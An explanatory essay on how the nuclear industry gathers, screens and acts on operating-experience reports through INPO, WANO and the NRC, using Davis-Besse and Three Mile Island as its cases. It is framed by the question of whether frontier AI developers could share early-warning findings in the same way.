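# How nuclear operators share operating experience through INPO and WANO, and whether AI developers could do the same

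## Why nuclear operators began to share their failures

Since about 1980, the companies that run nuclear power plants have shared reports of what goes wrong at their plants. Two private bodies organise this exchange. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, serves US operators, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with a coordinating office in London, links operators in more than thirty countries. Their staff gather reports from member plants, pick out the events that could recur elsewhere, write up the lessons and check whether members act on them. People in the industry use the term "operating experience" for what plant staff learn from events, near misses, equipment failures and good practice, and record for others to use.

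Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar problem. While testing a model or observing it in use, one of them may notice a sign that the model is approaching a dangerous capability or tendency. Other developers with similar models would want to hear about such an early-warning finding. Whether they could copy the nuclear exchange depends in part on why nuclear operators, who had largely kept their failures to themselves, began to share them.

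### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water carries the heat away to make steam. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep giving off heat. This decay heat starts at about 6 per cent of what the reactor produced at full power and then declines. If water no longer covers the fuel, decay heat alone can damage and then melt it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) explained that after a meltdown, the plant's staff would have to keep removing heat for many months.

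In a pressurised-water reactor, Devanney explains in *A Little Background*, the water that touches the fuel runs in a closed loop at about 150 atmospheres, which keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, holds the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens when pressure climbs too high and should close when pressure drops. If it sticks open, water escapes from the loop. Operators can stop the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve, if they know there is a leak. The instruments can easily mislead them. As pressure falls, water in the hot core starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level on the gauge rises while the loop is emptying.

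On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, but the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators, apparently trusting the level, interfered with the emergency pumps that were forcing water into the loop. The plant was running at only 9 per cent power, somebody shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences.

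Eighteen months later, at four in the morning of 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor was nearly identical to the one at Davis-Besse but was running close to full power. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it as proof that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, conditioned to keep the pressuriser from filling up, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Water escaped for more than two hours, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if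 the operators had left the pumps alone. Little radiation got out, and the Commission expected a negligible effect on physical health, but it estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

Davis-Besse was a near miss, an event that caused no serious harm but could have done so under slightly different conditions. It was also a precursor, an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to a serious accident and so gives warning of it. A precursor need not come close to causing harm. On the morning of the accident at Three Mile Island, some emergency feedwater valves that should have been open were shut, perhaps since a test two days earlier. The shut valves would have been a precursor even if the plant had run normally that day.

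Several people had understood the danger in time. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that if Davis-Besse had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the fuel would have lost its cover of water, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. In January 1978 an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed to the same likely mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, analyzed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell, and his analysis went to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards. None of the three warned the utilities before the accident.

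Davis-Besse was not an isolated case. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. One of these failures happened at Three Mile Island 2 itself, about a year before the accident. The plant's staff drew the wrong lesson from it and installed an indicator light, which misled the operators in March 1979.

Even if someone had sent Three Mile Island a warning, it might not have reached the people who needed it. The analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to do the screening. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person and could then wait months more. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The Commission described the general problem as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised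 safety issues and studied them to some depth but did not resolve them, and the lessons did not reach those who most needed them. For an exchange of reports to work, somebody had to decide which events mattered, and somebody at the receiving plant had to change a procedure or a training course.

### INPO and the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center

President Carter appointed the investigating commission two weeks after the accident. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its report of 30 October 1979, the commission called for the industry to set up a "systematic gathering, review, and analysis of operating experience at all nuclear power plants", with an international network to carry the results quickly to the plants concerned and realistic deadlines for any changes. It also recommended that the regulator, the NRC, look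 for patterns in abnormal events, send plants clear summaries of what others had learned, and impose substantial penalties on companies that failed to report new safety information.

The utilities began planning INPO before these recommendations were published, although popular accounts often present it as the industry's answer to them. In April 1979 they formed an oversight committee of eight senior executives. John Selby, chairman of a Michigan utility, recounted in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk he gave while the Kemeny report was in the news, that a policy committee of the industry's trade association then recommended an institute for plant operations. In August the NRC's Roger Mattson (1979) wrote of a meeting held on the 17th to discuss setting it up, and noted the industry's commitment to the idea. In October the Kemeny Commission itself mentioned the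 "recently created" institute as a possible vehicle for industry standards and independent evaluations. INPO was formally founded in December. The Commission's backing surely helped, but the utilities had already acted, probably in part because they feared what others would impose on them.

Even so, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, rather than INPO, handled news of events at first. The oversight committee had asked the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, to set up the Center. Its engineers drafted an analysis of the accident by the end of June and published 380 pages and 17 appendixes at the end of July. They worked from instrument charts, computer records and a data logger rather than anybody's recollection. The Center also became a clearinghouse. Some 60 companies named a coordinator to deal with it, it distributed 5,500 copies of a newsletter, and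 staff across the country used a computer system called NOTEPAD to read daily updates and get early alerts of significant events. The purposes Selby listed for INPO, by contrast, covered standards of excellence, plant evaluations and training.

The Center's study of the accident also gave the industry a reason to be selective about remedies. Its engineers found roughly two dozen contributing factors, and a small change in almost any one of them would have averted the damage. A warning about Davis-Besse was therefore only one of many things that could have saved the reactor. Selby concluded that the industry should carry out a few of the most important remedies thoroughly, because some remedies could conflict with one another and a long list would dilute the effort. His argument calls for some caution, since he spoke for companies that would have to pay for any remedy the regulator ordered.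 Still, it is consistent with what happened at Three Mile Island, where nobody had ranked the incoming reports.

INPO started work in early 1980. In March its chairman, William Lee of Duke Power, and its president, Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first commander of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, described its progress to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The transcript of that meeting, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), gives a budget of $11 million for the year and a staff of 36, of whom 11 were on loan from utilities. Wilkinson wanted INPO always to have some staff on loan, because they would take home what they had learned from seeing the good and the bad at many plants. The EPRI Journal (1980) presented the Center and INPO as the industry's two major new institutions, with the Center responsible for the technical side of safety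 and INPO for the operational side. That division did not last, and a later article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, *Overview of INPO and its programs*, describes INPO itself reviewing operating experience for precursors and for safety problems common to many plants.

### Chernobyl and WANO

INPO's founders were concerned only with the United States. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. According to WANO's own history, the accident ended any illusion that operators could work solely within their own companies or countries. On 15 May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found WANO. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported the organisers' claim that nearly all of the 150 bodies then operating nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had come to sign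 the charter. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator and WANO's first chairman, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us of the necessity".

WANO's first aims were modest. *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (Christian Science Monitor, 1989) listed a faster exchange of information on design and operation, a shared database, and direct contact between the staff of different plants. Tom Mitchell, a later chairman of WANO, recalled in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (2019) that members had at first agreed to limit the association to sharing operating experience and information on events. They began inspecting one another's plants in 1992, starting at Paks in Hungary. INPO developed in the opposite order, beginning with standards and evaluations and moving towards the exchange of information on events.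 Operators from rival blocs were evidently willing to share accounts of their failures before they would let foreign colleagues evaluate their plants.

WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. It works through four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, each with its own governing board and representatives on a world board above them. INPO is also based in Atlanta. In the July 2022 membership list that accompanies WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021*, the Atlanta centre's members include both INPO and individual American utilities.

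In that list WANO had 127 members. Geography only partly explains their choice of centre. Finland's Fortum, which runs Soviet-designed reactors, belonged to the Moscow centre, Ukraine's Energoatom to Paris and South Africa's Eskom to Atlanta, while Chinese companies were spread across all four centres. Iran's nuclear power company and several American ones were thus members of the same association, though politics still has some influence. Slovakia has since left the Moscow centre for Paris in protest at Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Nanias's Slovak blog post *WANO pre jadrových vedcov?*. WANO also has an office in Shanghai, which is in the second of three planned stages of becoming a centre, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. The association still sees a need to improve the exchange of lessons. At the close of its general meeting in 2026, its chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, said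 that the industry's success would depend on its "ability to learn faster", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026).

### Hostages of each other

The best-known explanation for this cooperation comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the American industry after Three Mile Island that draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees argues that nuclear operators are hostages of each other because, after one company's accident, the public loses confidence in all of them, regulators tighten the rules for all, and lenders and insurers grow wary of the whole industry. Every operator therefore has an interest in the safety of the worst-run plant, even if another company owns and controls it. In his account, this self-interest drove the utilities to build what he calls communitarian regulation, in which an industry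 holds its own members to common standards. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* credits Rees with sorting the Kemeny recommendations into four themes, one of which is learning from experience.

The executives' statements at the time support him. Selby told his audience that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". Lee told the regulators in March 1980 that the utilities now understood that they depended on one another, both for safety and for whether nuclear energy could contribute to the nation's supply at all. Both men had a case to make and wanted to reassure their audiences, so their words are weaker evidence of solidarity than the money the utilities contributed and the staff they lent. Solidarity was also easier for these companies than for direct rivals, because their service territories seldom overlapped.

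This thesis has two problems. First, the utilities were already hostages of each other in September 1977, when the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, yet nobody set up an exchange of operating experience. As Lord Marshall complained, the shared danger led them to act only after an accident had made it visible. Second, an interest in everybody else's safety does not by itself make a company disclose its own failures or pay for its own repairs, because each member could learn from the others' disclosures while avoiding the trouble itself. INPO's founders seem to have seen this second problem. Selby expected participation in INPO to become a condition of a new insurance scheme, which would give utilities enough incentive to join even though membership was voluntary.

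### What an operator gains by pooling

The motive to share mattered because shared reports could teach operators things they could not learn from their own plants. Suppose that a dangerous event happens on average once in 500 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If an operator can read reports from *N* reactors, the average wait for the event among them is 500/*N* years. If the events occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*Nt*/500).

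| Reactors whose reports an operator sees | Average time between events | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 years | 1% |
| 3 (a small utility) | about 167 years | 3% |
| 72 (United States, 1979) | about 7 years | 51% |
| 100 | 5 years | 63% |
| about 270 (world, 1979) | about 22 months | 93% |
| 440 (world, 2026) | about 14 months | 99% |

The fleet sizes for 1979 come from the Kemeny Commission, which counted 72 operating reactors in the United States and about 200 abroad. The last figure comes from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body that put the number of operating reactors at around 440 in September 2026. An operator with one reactor will most likely never see the event before it retires the plant. An operator who reads everybody's reports will hear of it roughly every 14 months and can prepare for it each time. Pooling reports lets more people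 learn from each event, but the rate of events will fall only if they act on what they learn.

The Rasmussen Report, a federal study from 1974, had estimated how often small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island would occur. American plants had since accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected in that time. No utility would have seen this in its own logbooks, because a company that had run two reactors for five years had only ten reactor-years to go by.

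The table shows the best case, in which every plant reports every event and the staff of every other reactor can learn from it. If operators report only half of events, the wait in a fleet of 440 grows from 14 months to 27. Reactors also differ, so a lesson about one manufacturer's relief valve matters only to plants that have the valve. If there are ten of those, the average wait is back to 50 years. But a lesson about a pressuriser level that rises while pressure falls applies to any pressurised-water reactor, whoever built it. Much of what an operator gains from a large fleet therefore depends on how broadly the person who writes up the event draws the lesson.

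## Reporting an event, screening it and writing up the lesson

Someone at the plant, usually a control-room operator or a maintenance worker, has to notice an event and report it before anyone can draw a broad lesson from it. The report goes first into the plant's own log. The law may then require the plant's owner to tell the regulator, and the owner may also tell INPO or WANO. Analysts at INPO and WANO choose the few events that matter to other plants.

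### The plant's own log

Plants try to collect far more reports than they will analyse. Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards, operators should require all staff to report events and encourage them to report near misses. The IAEA's *Best Practices in Identifying, Reporting and Screening Operating Experience* (2008) advises plants to set a low threshold for collecting reports, then rank them by clear criteria. Managers choose the thresholds for collecting and analysing reports, weighing the search for improvement against speed and available staff.

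*Operating Experience and Learning* (2015), a good-practice guide from Britain's Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, covers everything from unplanned reactor shutdowns to errors in written procedures. It emphasises near misses because workers often correct their own slips on the spot, leaving nothing to analyse unless they report them. These reports are also unusually frank, since the worker often knows why the slip happened and can discuss it freely because nobody was harmed. However, almost every organisation defines a near miss differently, so a difference between two plants' counts may only reflect different definitions.

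The way staff file a report affects what managers hear. An electronic form with fixed categories shows staff what managers want to know, but staff may misfile an event that fits none of the categories, or not report it at all. Contractors and visitors can also use a telephone hotline, but someone has to be available to answer it. Some plants also put out boxes for anonymous notes. The Forum advises managers to watch how much staff use these, since heavy use may mean the main procedure is not working well.

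Someone then screens each report to decide whether the plant must act at once, whether and how deeply to investigate, and whether to tell anyone outside the plant. At Wylfa, a nuclear station in Wales, the reporter's team leader investigated first, then sent every report to the engineer in charge of the shift, who checked it for urgent hazards. After a significant event, the IAEA expects the plant to review what happened before restarting the operation.

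### The report the law requires

American plants must report certain events to the NRC under two federal rules. Under 10 CFR 50.72 the plant's owner notifies the agency immediately, and under 10 CFR 50.73 it sends a written Licensee Event Report (LER). The NRC training chapter *Reportability* covers both duties.

The owner's staff check an event against a list, so they do not have to judge whether it would interest anyone else. The criteria in the NRC's reporting guidance include a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications (the binding operating limits in its licence), operation in a state that those specifications prohibit, a degraded or unanalysed condition, and an external threat. The list makes it harder for a company to dismiss an embarrassing event as unimportant. Staff still need judgement, because they have to recognise that a condition is degraded before they can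 report it.

The deadlines have grown longer. In the early 1980s, about a fifth of licensee event reports required notification within 24 hours, and the rest were due within 30 days. The 30-day limit still applied to written reports in 1988. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the reporting requirements from January 2001. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, gives a plant 60 days to report an event after discovering it. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a valve left in the wrong position can stay unreported for as long as nobody notices it.

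The NRC published a guide to the form in 1983, shortly before its new rule took effect in January 1984. The plant writes a short abstract and a longer text describing the event, its causes and what the plant did to correct them. It also picks codes for the causes, which let analysts count similar failures across the fleet. If the plant has not finished its analysis, it gives a date by which it expects to send more. By June 1984 researchers at the NRC were using LERs to estimate how often equipment failed, to find failures with a common cause and to identify possible precursors.

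The public can read and search these reports through the NRC's *Reports Associated with Events*. Technical experts at NRC headquarters also screen reported events for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, arrange inspections with the regional offices and in some cases send a notice to the whole industry. Any plant in the world could learn from American LERs without joining an organization, but it would first have to find the important ones.

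### What operators tell INPO and WANO

INPO built its first exchange largely on these compulsory reports. According to INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982), INPO joined the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center's programme in early 1980 and took over its management in 1981. Participating utilities mailed each LER to INPO and the NRC at the same time, so INPO's reviewers did not have to wait for the NRC to process it and put it in the public document room.

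LERs arrived too slowly for urgent news and often contained too little detail. INPO therefore asked every utility to post any important event promptly on NUCLEAR NOTEPAD, the utilities' computer system for alerts, and to name a person who would answer questions. INPO believed that early notice also reduced rumours and second-guessing by the rest of the industry. If INPO heard of an event that the utility had not posted, it called and asked the utility to post it. If the utility did not intend to, INPO asked permission to post a preliminary notice itself. A utility could therefore withhold early notice, but it was legally required to file an LER if the event met the NRC's criteria.

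| Report | Who decides to file it | Criterion | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant's own log | Any worker | Any event, near miss or concern | Promptly | Staff of the plant |
| Licensee Event Report | The plant's owner | Federal list (10 CFR 50.73) | 60 days after discovery | The public |
| Notice on NUCLEAR NOTEPAD (1982) | The utility | "Important" event | Promptly | Participants in INPO's network |
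| Report to WANO | The member | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | WANO members |

WANO members report events to the association too, and WANO updates chief nuclear officers on how many it has received and on notable trends. These updates and the annual analysis are on a website for members, so outsiders cannot easily tell how fully WANO's members report, though they can find out what American law requires of a plant.

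### How INPO screened reports

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to have procedures for learning from events at other plants. A utility working alone would have had to read several thousand reports a year just from American plants. The NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982), a letter to all operators, called this expensive and demanding for any one company and endorsed using INPO's network to screen the reports centrally. Each utility still had to act on whatever applied to its own plant.

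An experienced INPO engineer familiar with the type of equipment read each LER and filled in a one-page sheet used to sort events into three groups.

| Verdict | Examples of the criteria | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Failures in redundant systems during one event; two failures with a common cause; an event that went very differently from what engineers would expect; an event that could have been a greater threat under other conditions; an error that came from a fundamental misunderstanding of the plant | Alert to utilities and a detailed analysis |
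| Conditionally significant | A single failure in a system with no backup; an outage of ten days or more; an unusual release of radiation; a failure that kept recurring | Further checks, then a final verdict |
| Not significant | A single failure in a system with a backup; a minor leak; an instrument slightly out of tolerance | A second, independent reading, then storage |

The criteria mostly concern how an event unfolded or might have unfolded, and much less the damage it did. A single failure in a system with a backup normally counted as unimportant, because designers expect such failures and provide the backup for them. Two failures from one cause counted as significant even if they did no damage, since the same cause could disable both the equipment and its backup. To avoid duplicating work, INPO also let the reviewer mark an event as "significant by others" if, for example, the manufacturer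 or the NRC had already dealt with it adequately.

INPO had a second reviewer read only the reports that the first had dismissed. Suppose that 170 of a year's reports are significant and that a reviewer overlooks one in ten of them. One reviewer would miss 17. If a second reviewer is equally careful and works independently, both would miss only one in a hundred, or fewer than two a year. But almost every report has to be read twice, and the reviewers are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they work from the same text. If the plant left out the crucial fact, both will probably miss the report's significance.

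INPO acknowledged this weakness in its description of the programme, warning that a reviewer cannot always infer the significance of an event from the report and that even a simple event may have important but obscure implications. Reviewers could call the plant, the reactor's manufacturer or the firm that had designed the rest of the plant. The need for a call was sometimes obvious, but at other times reviewers relied on intuition. The sheet helped them to apply the same standard, but INPO did not expect it to replace their judgement.

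### Finding the cause and writing the report

Once a reviewer judged an event significant, INPO posted a Significant Event Report (SER) on NUCLEAR NOTEPAD, so that other plants heard of it before the analysis was finished. Utilities could comment on the event or correct the account. INPO and the affected utility then began what INPO called an action analysis, in which they tried to identify the underlying problem and find practical remedies.

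An investigation looks for the root cause, the underlying weakness that will produce the event again if nobody corrects it. For a major event, INPO sent a team to the plant, usually for two to five days, to interview staff and collect strip charts, computer printouts, logs, procedures and design data. The team then drafted a report and settled comments with the utility and the reactor's manufacturer before anyone else received it. Both had reasons to prefer a mild account, but they were also the most likely to spot technical mistakes. When a utility investigated an event at its own plant, INPO advised it to have a second group, independent of the plant's management, review the investigation.

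Analysts also searched INPO's file of past reports for similar events, because an event that deserved no action by itself could be important if several like it had occurred. Every six months, INPO summarized trends in all reported events, including those its reviewers had dismissed.

The share of root causes attributed to people depends on what investigators count. The IAEA put the share related to human factors at 60 to 65 per cent and counted supervisors and managers in that figure. INPO analysed 180 significant event reports from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes, slightly more than two per event. SAFTENG's *INPO Study showed 92% of all root causes were man-made*, a secondary account on a safety website, gives a much higher human share. The IAEA noted that designers and builders make errors too, and an analyst who counts those could attribute nearly every event to people. That would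 give operators little help in deciding what to change, since telling people to be more careful is a weaker remedy than giving them a clearer gauge or a better procedure.

If the analysis showed that plants should act, INPO normally issued a Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER). A standard SOER identified the original event report, summarised the event, explained why it was significant and gave recommendations. INPO colour-coded each one to suggest how quickly utilities should review it: red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt and green for normal. The recommendations described what a plant needed to achieve, and the utility decided whether they applied and which procedure, piece of equipment or training course to change.

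Both names are still in use, but SERs have changed. In the 1982 network, an SER was an early alert. WANO now describes its SERs as advisory documents with in-depth analysis, which members should review and act on where the lessons apply. It expects members to carry out an SOER's recommendations, and its peer review teams later check how well they have done so. WANO also writes shorter documents, such as a "Just-in-Time" sheet that a team can read before a particular job.

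### Davis-Besse on the 1982 screening sheet

WANO keeps its SERs and SOERs on its members' website, but INPO's 1982 screening sheet and the facts of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse are public. The reconstruction below applies the sheet to that event. Nobody wrote an SER or SOER about it at the time, because INPO did not yet exist.

A reviewer who knew that a relief valve had stuck open would begin with the failure of a single part. Whether that counted would depend on the sheet's follow-up questions, one of which was whether the failure had led to a loss of cooling water, as it had. The event would also meet at least three criteria in the "significant" group. The plant did not behave as the operators expected, since the water level rose while the pressure fell. The event could have been a greater threat under other conditions, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power. The operators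 also interfered with the emergency pumps because they misunderstood what the plant was doing.

INPO would then have posted a SER and begun an action analysis. The analysts could have found in their files that relief valves had stuck open at other Babcock & Wilcox plants. They would have summarised the leak in an SOER, probably printed in red, and explained that the same mistake at full power might uncover the fuel. They would probably have recommended that operators learn to recognise a stuck valve and never cut the emergency flow because of the pressuriser level alone.

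INPO had the benefit of hindsight in this exercise, because it wrote the sheet after Three Mile Island and knew what the Davis-Besse event had foreshadowed. The exercise also shows how the system could have failed. A reviewer who knew that people at the manufacturer and the NRC were aware of the danger might have marked the event "significant by others" and closed the file, although neither organisation had warned the utilities. INPO's definition of the code guards against this by requiring that the other organisation has dealt with the event adequately and told the right people, so a reviewer would have to check that the warning had gone out.

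### How many reports become lessons

The most complete public figures for the whole sequence are more than forty years old. For 1981, they give the following picture.

| Stage | Number in 1981 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LERs from American plants | 4,900 | INPO's count |
| Events that reached action analysis | About 150 to 200 | INPO's estimate of 3 to 4 per cent, applied to the LERs |
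| SERs | Probably similar | INPO issued a SER when it began an action analysis |
| SOERs | Fewer | Not every analysis led to recommendations; INPO's description gives no count |

On these figures, INPO's reviewers had about 20 LERs to read each working day, and about one report in 30 led to a detailed analysis. If the 180 reports from 1983 and 1984 were all the SERs from those years, INPO was issuing about 90 a year, fewer than the 1981 estimate implies. INPO may have become more selective, or the estimate of 3 to 4 per cent may have been too high.

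*Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, a separate study of LERs from 1980 and 1981, used event trees, which are diagrams of the different ways an event could continue depending on which safety systems work. It identified 58 precursors to severe core damage, or 29 a year. INPO was therefore analysing roughly five to seven times as many events as this stricter test would have selected. That seems reasonable, because INPO wanted to catch lessons about reliability and human error as well as the most dangerous events. INPO also had to decide while the news was still useful, whereas analysts doing such a study have more time.

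More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. American plants filed 900 licensee event reports in 1973 and 4,900 in 1981, and INPO attributed the rise mainly to stricter reporting requirements and a larger number of plants. The NRC then changed the reporting system with a rule that took effect in 1984, so comparisons of totals from before and after that date need to account for the change.

INPO dropped the name SEE-IN in late 2010. Andersen (2010), in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, told NRC colleagues that INPO now called the product "INPO Operating Experience" and described the change as administrative. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures, which the NRC combines with LERs in its published reliability studies. Recent INPO figures comparable to those from 1981 are not easy to find, and WANO's counts are for members. The 1981 proportions can give designers of a new exchange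 a rough guide to workload, but they may no longer describe INPO.

### The exchange between governments

Governments have a parallel system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) operate jointly. Member states submit reports to the IRS, while operators report to WANO.

The IRS receives few reports. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* counted 258 for 2012 to 2014, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience* gives 246 for 2015 to 2017. That is a little over 80 a year, or roughly one report every five years for each of the world's 440 or so reactors. By comparison, American plants sent the NRC nearly 70 LERs per reactor in 1981, assuming the fleet was still close to the 72 reactors of 1979. The two figures measure different things, because national authorities send the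 IRS only selected events, evidently those whose lessons they judge worth sharing abroad.

A group of experts oversaw the system and the quality of its reports. They met periodically to share news of incidents, look for trends and discuss what countries had done in response (NEA, 2019). About every three years, the agencies publish a review of the lessons. For the 2015 to 2017 edition, consultants sorted all 246 events by their importance for safety and the value of their lessons, and planned the review around the most important categories (NEA, 2021). The published lessons fall under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. The editors also added a glossary and wrote for readers outside the industry.

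These public reviews have an advantage over WANO's analyses, which stay with its members, but some detail is lost. Researchers for SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, searched the database for events in which one cause both started an accident sequence and disabled the equipment needed to stop it. SKI's *Identification of common cause initiating events using the NEA IRS database* reported that some very tricky events still needed deeper analysis, mostly because the reports summarised them in rather general terms. To learn more, an analyst would have to ask experts at the plants. INPO had the same problem with LERs in 1982 and kept a list of people to telephone for details.

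### How reports get lost

Many events never enter the system. The British Safety Directors Forum found that workers keep quiet even at plants with a strong safety culture. Some find the form too complicated, fear punishment or embarrassment, or know that a report will create extra work for them. Others have reported before and heard nothing back, or think they can handle the problem themselves. Companies have their own reasons, such as concern about how journalists and shareholders will react. A long-standing problem is especially awkward to report, because the report also reveals that nobody mentioned it earlier. The industry's rules deal with secrecy partly for this reason.

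Unreported events are difficult to measure. The Forum suggests comparing the number of minor reports with the number of serious events, reasoning that a plant with many small reports is catching problems early. World Nuclear News' *UK regulator charts progress of event reporting*, which covers April 2001 to March 2015, shows this pattern in Britain, where the total number of reports had risen in recent years but the number important for nuclear safety had not. Better reporting is a plausible explanation, but a lower reporting threshold would have produced the same result even if workers were as reluctant as before to admit a serious mistake.

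Other reports arrive too late. A plant that takes its full 60 days to file an LER may leave other plants with the same fault unwarned for two months, unless it has also sent INPO an early notice. The regulator's review may take longer still, since the NRC tells its inspectors to complete their review of an LER within a year of receiving it, starting with the riskier ones. The IAEA has urged states to give their national organisations enough resources to report to the IRS on time. In 1982 INPO dealt with the delay by posting news of an event in an SER first and sending the SOER when the analysis was ready. Warning others before an event is fully explained saves time, but the warnings will sometimes be wrong. INPO accepted some errors in its early notices and invited utilities to correct them.

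Analysis can also be too shallow to help. Investigators who stopped at the faulty relief valve at Davis-Besse would have missed the broader lesson, which they could find only by asking why the operators had interfered with the pumps. INPO used interviews, plant visits and requests for more information to find such lessons, but these took skilled people and time, so it could use them for only a few per cent of events.

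Finally, staff at the receiving plant may have too much to read. Analysts at Three Mile Island had struggled with incoming reports before the accident. Afterwards, the NRC required plants to keep unimportant information from obscuring urgent items. INPO advised utilities to rely mainly on their own plants, their suppliers, the NRC and SEE-IN, because other sources mostly repeated the same news. Each plant then had to decide which of the remaining reports applied to it.

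At this point, staff can discard a good lesson by looking for differences between the other plant and their own. The Forum warns that this bias makes a similar event more likely. A different reactor type or manufacturer is not usually enough reason to dismiss a report, since people and managers can make mistakes at any plant. Staff should ask how the event could happen at their plant, and whether they use similar components, have similar working practices or have already had a similar event. If they still decide that the report does not apply, the Forum advises them to record why, so that someone else can check the decision.

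## Checking that members act on the lessons

The NRC, INPO and WANO each check whether staff act on reports that they decide apply to their plant. The NRC began by checking how a plant handles the reports it receives.

### Inside the receiving plant

After the accident, the NRC required companies to have procedures for learning from events at their own plants and at others. Companies had to pass the lessons to operators and other staff and build them into training. This rule was item I.C.5 in NUREG-0737, a list of requirements, according to the NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures*.

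The procedures had to cover seven points. The table shows how the points would have applied to a warning about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse if INPO and the rule had existed in 1977 and the warning had reached Three Mile Island.

| What the procedures had to do | What staff at Three Mile Island might have done |
|---|---|
| Say who reviews reports, informs staff and updates training | Give the warning to a named engineer, who involves the operations and training managers |
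| Set out the steps from a recommendation to a change at the plant | Rewrite the emergency procedure for a leak through the relief valve |
| Say who receives which kind of report | Send this one to control-room operators and their technical advisers |
| Tell people at once if the news cannot wait for routine training | Brief each crew before its next shift |
| Keep unimportant reports from burying urgent ones | Hold back that month's reports of minor leaks |
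| Resolve contradictions before passing information on | Reconcile the habit of keeping the pressuriser from filling up with the new advice to leave the emergency pumps running |
| Audit the whole process periodically | Check months later that crews recognise a stuck valve |

In its 1982 description of the SEE-IN network, INPO advised utilities to have one person, thoroughly familiar with the network, receive every SER and SOER. A group drawn from several disciplines should then confirm that the event was significant and decide whether the report, or each recommendation in it, applied to the plant. INPO could not write a separate report for every plant, so it asked these groups for a "thoughtful and searching review" in case the report's relevance to their plant was not obvious. If the lesson applied, people from all the disciplines concerned should work out what to do. The utility should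 track each report from arrival to final decision and periodically check whether its actions had been the right ones.

Present-day procedures follow a similar pattern. Eskom's *Processing of Industry Operating Experience in Nuclear Engineering* (2024), written for engineers at South Africa's state utility, makes named people in each department responsible for handling industry reports. If each report has a named owner and is on a tracking list, managers can at least see which are overdue, as some were for months at Three Mile Island.

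In a letter that appears to date from the 1980s, the NRC reported that the early results of screening by the NRC, INPO and others were below what its reviewers had expected. Plants were making fewer voluntary changes to equipment, procedures and training than expected, component failures and events had fallen less, and less information was reaching operators and technicians directly. The reviewers also found that the volume of reports was degrading the plants' programmes, which the fifth point in the table was supposed to prevent.

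The NRC inspects these programmes only briefly. In a 2005 procedure for checking item I.C.5, it estimated that an inspector would need 12 hours per reactor facility. That is enough time to read the plant's procedure and follow a few reports through the files, but not enough to find out whether a night shift would recognise a stuck valve. INPO's visits are longer, but INPO told utilities not to count them as the internal audit that the NRC required.

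### INPO's evaluation teams

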